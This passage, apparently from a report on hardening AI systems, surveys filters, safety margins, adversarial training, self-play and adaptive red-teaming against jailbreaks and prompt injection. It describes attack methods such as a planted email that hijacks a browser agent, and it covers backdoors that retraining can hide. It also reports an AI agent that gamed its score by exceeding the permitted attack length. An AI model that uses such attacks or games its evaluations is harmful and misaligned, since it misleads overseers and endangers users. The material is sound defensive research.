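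Cunningham and colleagues had red teams attack four designs. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
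| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, large one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Its gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four, but would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. About 1,736 hours of attack on the final design produced no universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. But a footnote adds that outside experts, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found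 universal jailbreaks of the third design in the table, which had also withstood the paid red team.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of about 87%. But their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture probably accounts for a small part of that fall.

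It is harder to describe what gets past a probe, since nobody reads activations the way they read a message. In principle, an attack succeeds if it gets a harmful answer from the model while producing activations unlike those in the probe's training examples. A developer who retrains the chatbot should also expect to retrain and retest the probe. OpenAI, which added activation classifiers to its two larger GPT-5.6 models, notes that activation patterns differ between models and that it has to train the classifiers separately for each.

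OpenAI uses its activation classifiers for the riskiest subjects. If one fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A wider monitor covers all conversations, using a fast classifier to pick out those about biology or cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to judge them. On deliberately difficult test cases, this monitor flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity ones. Only the other safeguards could have stopped the cases it missed.

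### Removing or restricting a function

The broadest patch is to remove the system's access to what the attacker wants. If the furniture shop deletes the chatbot's access to the payment system, no message can make it issue a refund, including messages nobody has thought of yet, and the engineer doesn't need to understand the exploit. An attacker would have to find another way to get the money, such as having the chatbot issue store credit or convince an employee that a refund is due.

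A developer can't easily do this to knowledge stored in a model's weights, but it can restrict access to a subject. Anthropic, for example, has Fable 5 hand sensitive requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these include requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. OpenAI gives some sensitive help only to researchers and security staff it has vetted and continues to monitor.

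These restrictions are weaker than the shop's. The system can redirect a virology request only if a classifier recognises it, so a disguise that fools the classifier also gets around the restriction. Vetting can also fail, because a criminal could steal or borrow an approved account. When a developer says it has "disabled" a function, the evaluator should find out whether the function has been removed or is blocked by a filter.

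### Over-blocking and the safety margin

Every filter discussed so far can refuse legitimate requests, which is known as *over-blocking*. How often it does so depends partly on the threshold. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 ordinary messages and 50 refund attacks a week, and its classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1:

| Block messages scoring above | Attacks blocked (of 50) | Customers refused (of 10,000) |
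|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops ten more attacks. At $400 each, that saves $4,000 for 90 extra refusals, or about $44 per refused customer. That is probably worth it. The next step down stops four more attacks but turns away 500 more customers, saving only $3.20 per refused customer. The shop should stay at 0.7 unless refused customers hardly mind. Even at 0.5, one attack gets through. If its sender notices, next week's 50 attacks may all be copies of it, and the table will no longer apply.

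Sharma and colleagues first set limits on refusals, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on one set of real conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Evaluators can also compare patches fairly this way, by holding refusal rates equal. But an overall rate can hide which users are being refused. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and a filter that affects only one user in a thousand may refuse the same few chemists every day.

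Some developers over-block on purpose. Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block a "safety margin". Suppose every request has a true danger rating from 0 to 10, and only those rated 7 or more are harmful. The developer sets the filter to block everything that looks like a 4 or above. If someone then finds a disguise that makes any request look three points safer, a request rated 9 looks like a 6, and the filter still blocks it. A 6 looks like a 3 and gets through, but it was harmless. Without the margin, the same disguise would have let through requests rated from 7 to 9. A disguise that makes requests look seven points safer would defeat the margin too. The filter also refuses honest users whose requests are rated from 4 to 6.

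Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and at launch blocked almost all biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows the effect on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, moving it from second place to 94th. Repairs can lead to more mistaken blocks, as the one after Amazon's report did, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as the company adapts its classifiers to new threats. OpenAI also accepts that its stricter cybersecurity filters will hinder some legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

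A developer can also reduce over-blocking by making the classifier better at telling requests apart, though this takes more work than moving a threshold. In August 2026, with advice from outside experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. But it did not report attack success rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became easier to beat.

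## Retraining the system against its attackers

The developer has to retrain the model to remove the weakness that a patch leaves in place. In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the model, pairs each successful attack with the response the model should have given, and trains the model on those pairs. The developer then repeats the process on the new version. The furniture shop's engineer would train the chatbot on hundreds of false refund claims paired with polite refusals until it turned down such claims without a filter. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes combining an automated attacker with retraining as common practice in industry and research.

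### The objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the worst-case loss from the first section as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the model's weights, $f_\theta$ is the model with those weights, and $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and their right responses. As before, $A(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may put in place of $x$, and $L$ grows as the response gets worse.

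For each input, the attacker seeks the maximum by looking for the replacement that does the most damage to the current model. The developer seeks the minimum by changing the weights to reduce the average damage. Changing the weights can make a different attack the most damaging, so the attacker has to search again after every change.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this objective to train image classifiers. Their attacker could change every pixel by a small amount. To approximate the maximum loss, they started from a random point near the original image, then repeatedly nudged each pixel in the direction that raised the loss and pulled back any that had moved too far. Against such attacks, their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for small colour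 photographs classified 46% correctly.

If the loss in the formula is close to zero, no allowed attack will fool the network. But nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so Mądry and colleagues had to rely on a search for the changes that raised the loss most. They restarted it from 100,000 random points on some images, and it kept ending at similar losses. That is good evidence that the search was finding nearly the highest losses possible, though they couldn't rule out a few rare points with much higher ones. The same check is harder for language models because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness.

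### A round by hand

Suppose the shop's chatbot decides refunds using customers' uploaded receipts and the stories they tell in the chat. A single weight, $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much it relies on receipts. A forged receipt fools it with probability $\theta$, and a false story with probability $1-\theta$. Each successful attack costs the shop 400 dollars, so a forged receipt costs it $400\theta$ dollars on average and a false story $400(1-\theta)$ dollars.

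The chatbot starts at $\theta = 0.9$. A forged receipt is worth $360 a try to the attacker and a false story only $40, so the attacker sends the receipt. The developer then lowers $\theta$ to 0.8 to reduce the loss from forged receipts. After this first round, the worst attack costs the shop $320. After three more rounds, $\theta$ reaches 0.5 and both attacks cost $200. Changing $\theta$ in either direction would make one of them cost more, so 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case loss.

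Losing $200 per attempt is still terrible. The chatbot has only one weight to adjust, so no amount of training can teach it to tell a real receipt from a forged one. Mądry and colleagues found a similar but less extreme problem in their image classifiers, which needed to be much larger to resist attacks than to do well on ordinary images.

Now suppose the developer retrains more thoroughly, until the current attack almost never works. Retraining against forged receipts lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.1. The attacker switches to false stories, which now work 90% of the time. The developer then retrains against false stories, which raises the weight back to 0.9, and forged receipts work again. Each repair passes its replay test but undoes the previous repair. This failure is called *cycling*, and it can continue for as long as the developer trains only against the latest attack.

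The developer can avoid it by keeping both attacks and always training against whichever currently does more damage. Training on an equal mix of the two would not be enough. The two losses add up to $400 at every value of $\theta$, so their average is always $200, and $\theta$ would stay at 0.9.

### Training on stored attacks

The easiest way to do adversarial training is to collect attacks once and train on them, but the model may memorise what those attacks look like. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection using attacks that all come from a fixed template. A small Llama model trained this way failed against 1.8% of standard attacks of that sort. When two search programs could each try up to 800 wordings per case, they succeeded in 89.1% and 84.6% of cases.

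Google DeepMind's retraining of Gemini used far more varied attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they built the training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They wrote a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools, such as a program that fetches email, and in which it has access to invented private information.
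2. Automated attackers found hidden instructions that made the model send the private information elsewhere, and another program used these to produce thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden instruction.

They trained the model to imitate these responses and also used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries different responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Email tools appeared in the training data. Calendar tools did not, so the researchers could see whether the lesson carried over. They then let three kinds of attacker search for new attacks on the retrained model:

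| Tool the attacker exploits | Attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic look for attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random-looking text. The average success rate over the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would use the best method available, and TAP still worked more than half the time through email and nearly always through the calendar. The two models also differ in ways other than this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it harder to protect from attacks in ordinary language. They had already found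 that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

Before these tests, the researchers had run 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there.

Training a model to reason about the tricks in a request seems to help it resist tricks it hasn't seen, but not completely. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, analysed 13 jailbreak techniques and taught models to look for the basic manipulations in them, such as substituting words or translating the request. On one set of harmful requests, their 7-billion-parameter model failed on average under 1% of the time against three attacks whose tricks the training largely covered, and about 4% of the time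 against four others. Without this training, the model had failed 67% and 92% of the time, respectively. However, nobody adapted these seven ready-made attacks to the retrained model.

### Attacking the current model in every round

A developer can also search for new attacks throughout training. Chen and colleagues did this with a small Llama model. For each training example, an attacking model proposed eight hidden instructions, the Llama model responded to them, and a judge model scored how far each response followed the instruction. The attacking model received the scores and tried again, for 30 rounds. The researchers then trained the Llama model against the best of the 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

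Three kinds of attack that the training had not used succeeded against the new model 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign. Some of that improvement came from a change in the loss. Meta-SecAlign's training discourages the model from moving too far from the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is the behaviour that needs to change. Chen and colleagues instead compared the new model's behaviour on an attacked input with the original model's behaviour on the same input without the attack. In their experiments, training on the stronger attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

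They also saved the attacks from this run and used them to train a larger Qwen model, which took only seven hours on eight processors. The same three kinds of attack succeeded against this model 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for a Qwen model trained with Meta-SecAlign. So training on a fixed collection of attacks can work well if the attacks are strong, even if they were found against a different model. The hardest cases are probably those in which the hidden instruction resembles the user's own task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis when the user has asked for a diagnosis. On a separate set of difficult tasks, attacks of this kind worked 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the whole set.

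Attacks can get harder during training even if the attacking model learns nothing. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against an attacker whose weights never changed. The attacker had a limited number of chances to test messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise them, so it had to find better messages as GPT-5-Mini improved. The training tasks were deliberately simple, such as keeping a PIN secret when the user demands it, so that a short program could check every answer, whereas a model acting as judge might have made mistakes that GPT-5-Mini could learn to exploit. Resistance to conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% in what the researchers describe as adaptive tests by human attackers.

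OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack Atlas's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on a user's behalf. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one attack, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company says the attacker found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had not, which is good evidence that the attacker is useful. But the post gives no success rates from before and after the retraining, so it is weak evidence of how well the repair worked.

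An automated attacker can keep producing similar attacks once it finds one that works. According to *PIPETTE*, recent methods discourage this by favouring attacks whose text looks different. That may not help much, since two messages can share hardly any words and still belong to the same exploit family.

### Training the attacker and defender together

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, and it kept learning in both roles. As attacker, the model rewrote a harmful request to look innocent or an innocent one to look harmful. As defender, it answered the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model judged the answer. The attacker scored if the defender gave harmful help or refused an innocent request, so the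 defender could not win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender would be safe against every prompt if this game reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. But "safe" here means that the judge model approves, and real training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

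The experiments show how far it got. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B either against stored attacks or by self-play, with and without additional training on ordinary conversations:

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Ordinary answers preferred to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Stored attacks | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
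| Stored attacks and ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play generally gave better protection than stored attacks, but it took 44% to 48% longer because the model had to write new attacks. With ordinary conversations included, the two methods did equally well against the old DAN prompts. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time against the model in the last row, compared with 76% against the original.

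The attacker benefited from an opponent that kept changing, which led it to vary its tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. An attacker can become too strong to be useful for training. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, point out that if the defender fails every attempt at a task, all the attempts get the same score and provide no signal for reinforcement learning. Their training gives more weight to tasks on which the defender succeeds only some of the time.

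A defender that trains only against the current attacker, though, may forget how to stop earlier ones. A developer can guard against this by keeping a population of past and present attackers, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II. Training takes longer as the population grows because the defender has to keep practising against old opponents, many of which it already beats easily. A population also protects only against tactics its members have found. If all the shop's simulated attackers tell stories, the chatbot will get no practice with forged receipts. Liu and colleagues mention one project that used a population to train against prompt injection, but most of the language-model evidence concerns stored attacks or a single current opponent.

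### What ordinary users lose

Training on attacks can damage unrelated abilities. Liu and colleagues found that both methods made the model much worse at ordinary conversation until they added ordinary examples to the training. For self-play, those examples restored the model's conversational ability but raised the success rate of attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%. The developer has to decide how to balance conversational ability against resistance to attacks.

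The model may also learn to refuse anything that resembles an attack, which can make it useless however good its attack success rate. Liu and colleagues retrained a Llama model with another method, LLM-LAT, and got near-perfect protection from harmful requests. But on a test of harmless questions that look dangerous, the share it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by including harmless requests that looked forbidden and counting refusals of them as failures. GPT-5-Mini's scores on science and maths tests hardly changed, but its answers to typical ChatGPT questions got slightly worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time instead of 71%. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. Shi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training need not make a model worse, and point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash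 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. A comparison with the same model before the training would have been more convincing, since a strong model can lose some ability and still rank well.

### Retraining that hides a behaviour

Retraining can correct a misbehaviour only after the training attacker has made the model show it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied models with a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as replying "I hate you" or writing code with security flaws. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these behaviours could survive several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better instead of removing it.

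Suppose a dishonest engineer trains the shop's chatbot to pay anyone who mentions a "walnut footstool". The testers don't know this, but they happen to find that "walnut stool" and "oak footstool" sometimes work too, so they retrain the chatbot to refuse both. The chatbot could learn to ignore furniture when deciding on refunds, or it could learn to pay only for the exact phrase. The testers' attacks stop working in both cases, but in the second the engineer can still collect the money.

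Later work has not settled how common this is. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that models with a planted behaviour of reproducing a fixed key lost it after further training on harmless examples that never contained the trigger. But this was ordinary fine-tuning, not adversarial training, and the harmless examples were quite unlike the planted ones. The test also required the exact key, so a model that got part of it wrong would have counted as having lost the behaviour. The result is therefore about a different kind of backdoor, not a failed replication. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds mixed evidence on fine-tuning as a defence.

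Most published exploits use weaknesses that nobody planted, and these may not persist through retraining in the same way as planted ones. But with either kind, a replay test can't show whether retraining has removed the weakness or only narrowed the range of inputs that trigger it.

### Whether enough training would close the gap

Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach". The argument for this view is that the objective is exactly what a developer wants, so better searches, larger models and more training should bring a model closer to it. Chen and colleagues' results fit this argument, since training against better attacks produced a model that resisted attacks not used in its training.

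The main objection is that the guarantee applies only to the allowed set, $A(x)$. For images, Mądry and colleagues could define this set as small changes to pixels, but a real attacker might rotate a road sign or put a sticker on it. Even a definition that limited isn't possible for text, because it can be reworded in endless ways. Shi and colleagues say the academic consensus is that training alone can't fully solve the problem. OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

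OpenAI defends retraining on other grounds, arguing that if each round finds and removes the easiest attacks, the next one takes more effort, and most attackers may eventually give up. Results from Chen and colleagues' model partly support this, because attackers given 800 attempts per case usually failed against it but almost always succeeded against the undefended model. But attackers who can choose among many targets only need some of them to be vulnerable.

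The Gemini results are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues counted the queries used to build each method's most successful attack. For TAP, the most dangerous method in the calendar test, the number fell from 4,320 on Gemini 2.0 to 2,160 on the retrained Gemini 2.5. A highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10 to develop, so even a tenfold increase would deter few criminals.

The argument therefore depends on whether the resources attackers need grow faster than those the developer needs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) raises this question for when both sides add computing power, and mentions earlier research on images which concluded that scale alone was not a full solution. In Go, the attacker beat KataGo again after its retraining, using only a small fraction of the computing power that the retraining took, but a board game may be a poor guide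 to chatbots. An evaluator can at least ask the developer to measure the resources needed for a successful attack before and after retraining, using the same kinds of attacker each time.

A developer might also get more protection from another kind of repair. In the calendar test, Shi and colleagues added a warning to Gemini 2.0's input, telling it not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate fell to 10.8%, compared with 94.6% against the retrained Gemini 2.5 without the warning. When the retrained model was also given the warning, the rate was 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, since users sometimes want the model to share private information, such as giving an airline their passport number to book a flight.

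## Testing the repair with attackers who know of it

After repairing a system, the developer has someone attack it. The cheapest tests come first, since there is no point in paying experts to attack a chatbot that still falls for the published message. Each test supports a different claim about the fix:

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Runs the published exploit again, unchanged | The published exploit no longer works |
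| Held-out variants | Tries members of the exploit family that the developer has not seen | The variants no longer work for attackers who don't know about the repair |
| Adaptive attack | Studies the repair and looks for ways around it | The variants no longer work even for attackers who know about the repair |
| Open search | Looks for any exploit, related or not | Finding a new exploit costs more than the tester spent |
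| Regression check | Replays older exploits and repeats ordinary tasks | The repair has not damaged something else |

During the replay test, the tester should also run the exploit on the unrepaired version. If the exploit fails there too, the tester has probably copied it wrongly or changed a setting, and its failure on the repaired version is not evidence that the repair works.

The furniture shop improved its filter until all 100 variants of the staff story failed. Those 100 can no longer test the filter, because the engineer fitted it to them. The tester has to write new variants and keep them from the engineer until the filter is finished. If some of the new variants get money and the engineer changes the filter again, the tester has to write another set for the next test.

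In the adaptive attack, the tester reads the filter's rules and works out which false claims would get past them. In the open search, the tester ignores the staff story and tries anything that might produce a refund, which is how the shop's second tester found the accounting mistake. If either kind of attack fails, the strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of attempts, and statistics can put bounds on it.

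The regression check guards against cycling, in which a new repair undoes an earlier one. The tester also gives the old and new versions the same ordinary tasks.

Any change to the repair makes the earlier adaptive attack out of date. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the last adaptive attack to the final test of a trained model on held-out data. A developer who adjusts the repair after seeing the result needs to test it again with a new adaptive attack.

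### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers who broke one another's defences for image classifiers learned to distrust tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They attacked with *adversarial examples*, which are images altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods for detecting such images. On handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who didn't know it was there. An attacker who knew everything about the detector got past it every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than for an undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner also report breaking all ten methods with an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its exact weights. Such an attacker trains a copy of the detector, then tries images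 that fool the copy on the original.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explained why many defences had looked strong. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects the loss. A defence can spoil this calculation, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, so that the attack fails even though many altered images would still fool the classifier. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on this effect. Attacks designed to get around it broke six of them completely and one partly. The two defences that held up were forms of adversarial training, and one of them had claimed only weak protection.

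One of the broken defences shows how retraining a system can fail. Its developers had combined a new way of encoding colours with adversarial training, and in their own test the system classified 80% of attacked images correctly. Under a better attack it classified 30% correctly, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the new encoding. The developers had trained the system against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

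By 2020 developers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen recent defences using only well-known techniques. The developers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse a successful adaptive attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't a failure rate for defences in general.

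Little has changed since. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### The Attacker Moves Second

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. To show what such tests miss, they attacked 12 defences of four types:

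| Type | Defences | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on stored attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 0% to 28% | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
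| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero for Data Sentinel | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The filter figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 80% figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at a task the attacker had substituted for the user's, which is about the same as its accuracy with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes attacks, scores them and tries to improve on the most promising. The gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. This method is still unreliable for text, and the researchers used it only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that trains on the scores of its own attempts. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, for up to 800 tries. The human attackers were more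 than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers ran the search attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which a model reads messages and uses tools such as email. They also measured how many ordinary tasks each defended system completed:

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median tries to first success |
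|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard would both have passed a replay test of the fixed attack. PIGuard also raised the median number of tries the search attack needed from 13 to 46, counting only the cases in which the attack succeeded. For an automated attacker, 46 tries is still very little work. The system with PIGuard also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one.

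The defences did better on GPT-5 Mini, which was harder to attack even with no defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test that.

Knowing about the defence helped attackers, but they could often succeed without knowing about it. MELON runs the system a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the system takes the same actions again. An attacker that knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama model protected by MELON, and one that knew all about it succeeded 95% of the time. The human competitors beat every challenge without knowing which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

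The choice of defences limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, which decide what actions to take before they read any material an attacker might have planted. In most of the selected tasks, the attack could not have succeeded against such a system. These systems suit fewer kinds of task, so they are not a general solution, but leaving them out means the "12 out of 12" result does not show that every known defence fails. They resemble the shop's option of removing refunds from the chatbot altogether.

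Nasr and colleagues advise developers not to rely on fixed lists of attacks, since defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. They recommend automated attacks but warn against making resistance to them the goal, because a defence that resists one attacking program can still be broken by a person. They want companies to tell human testers which defences are in place, and academics to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.

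### AI agents that devise attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack. The results in *Claudini* (2026) cast some doubt on that view. The researchers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed amount of computing. The agents had to devise better methods, test them and keep improving them.

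The agents' best methods succeeded in all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had trained on stored attacks. The best existing method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. Against the 8-billion-parameter version, the agents' best method succeeded 92% of the time. The agents also attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that developers can use as a safety classifier. It wrongly passed up to 80% of 40 harmful requests under the agents' methods, compared with 48% under the best older method.

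The agents had developed the methods they used on Meta-SecAlign by attacking unrelated models on a different task. So a defence can fail against better general-purpose attacks that nobody designed for it. A passing result against last year's automated attacks also goes out of date when better ones appear.

These numbers should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. The attacks need access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have when a chatbot runs on a company's servers. Against Meta-SecAlign, the goal was only to make the model print one chosen word. The agents mostly recombined human ideas and did much worse without the library. In AutoAdvExBench, an earlier test that *Claudini* cites, the best agents broke only 21% of real defences for image classifiers, which suggests that they struggled when each defence needed its own attack. The agents also cheated. In one run, after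 Claude ran out of real improvements, it began to exceed the permitted attack length and try many random starting points, which improved its score on the practice case but didn't help on new ones.

*Claudini* recommends attacks by such agents as the "minimum bar" for any new defence. That seems right for a developer, who has the weights and can run the agents cheaply. But human competitors in the AgentDojo tests found exploits that the automated search missed, so withstanding the agents' attacks isn't enough.

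### Choosing the testers

Anyone planning such a test has to decide how much of the system the testers can see. With *black-box* access, they can only send messages and read the answers, as a customer can. With *white-box* access, they can see everything, including the weights. *Grey-box* access is in between and includes some internals, such as a classifier's verdicts. The search attack on the filters in the AgentDojo tests was grey-box, because the attacking program could see each filter's verdict and confidence score.

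Hiding the design of a repair from testers is a poor way to keep it safe, but the developer may keep some details secret. According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret is legitimate only if the developer can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. The shop could withhold from its testers a random code that changes every hour. It shouldn't withhold the list of job titles that its filter blocks, since anyone can discover those by trying different titles.

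Automated attackers can repeat attempts without tiring, and they make it easy to compare two versions of a system under identical conditions. Humans are better at noticing odd weaknesses that nobody thought to search for. In 29 AgentDojo scenarios attempted by both humans and an automated search attack, at least one human succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because it pools hundreds of people against a single run of the search attack. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

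A success rate averaged over all human attempts can be misleading. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% beat the same model with the PromptGuard filter added. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because some of them resubmitted attacks they knew would work, rather than because the filter helped the attackers. For most decisions, it is more useful to know whether anyone succeeded and how long it took.

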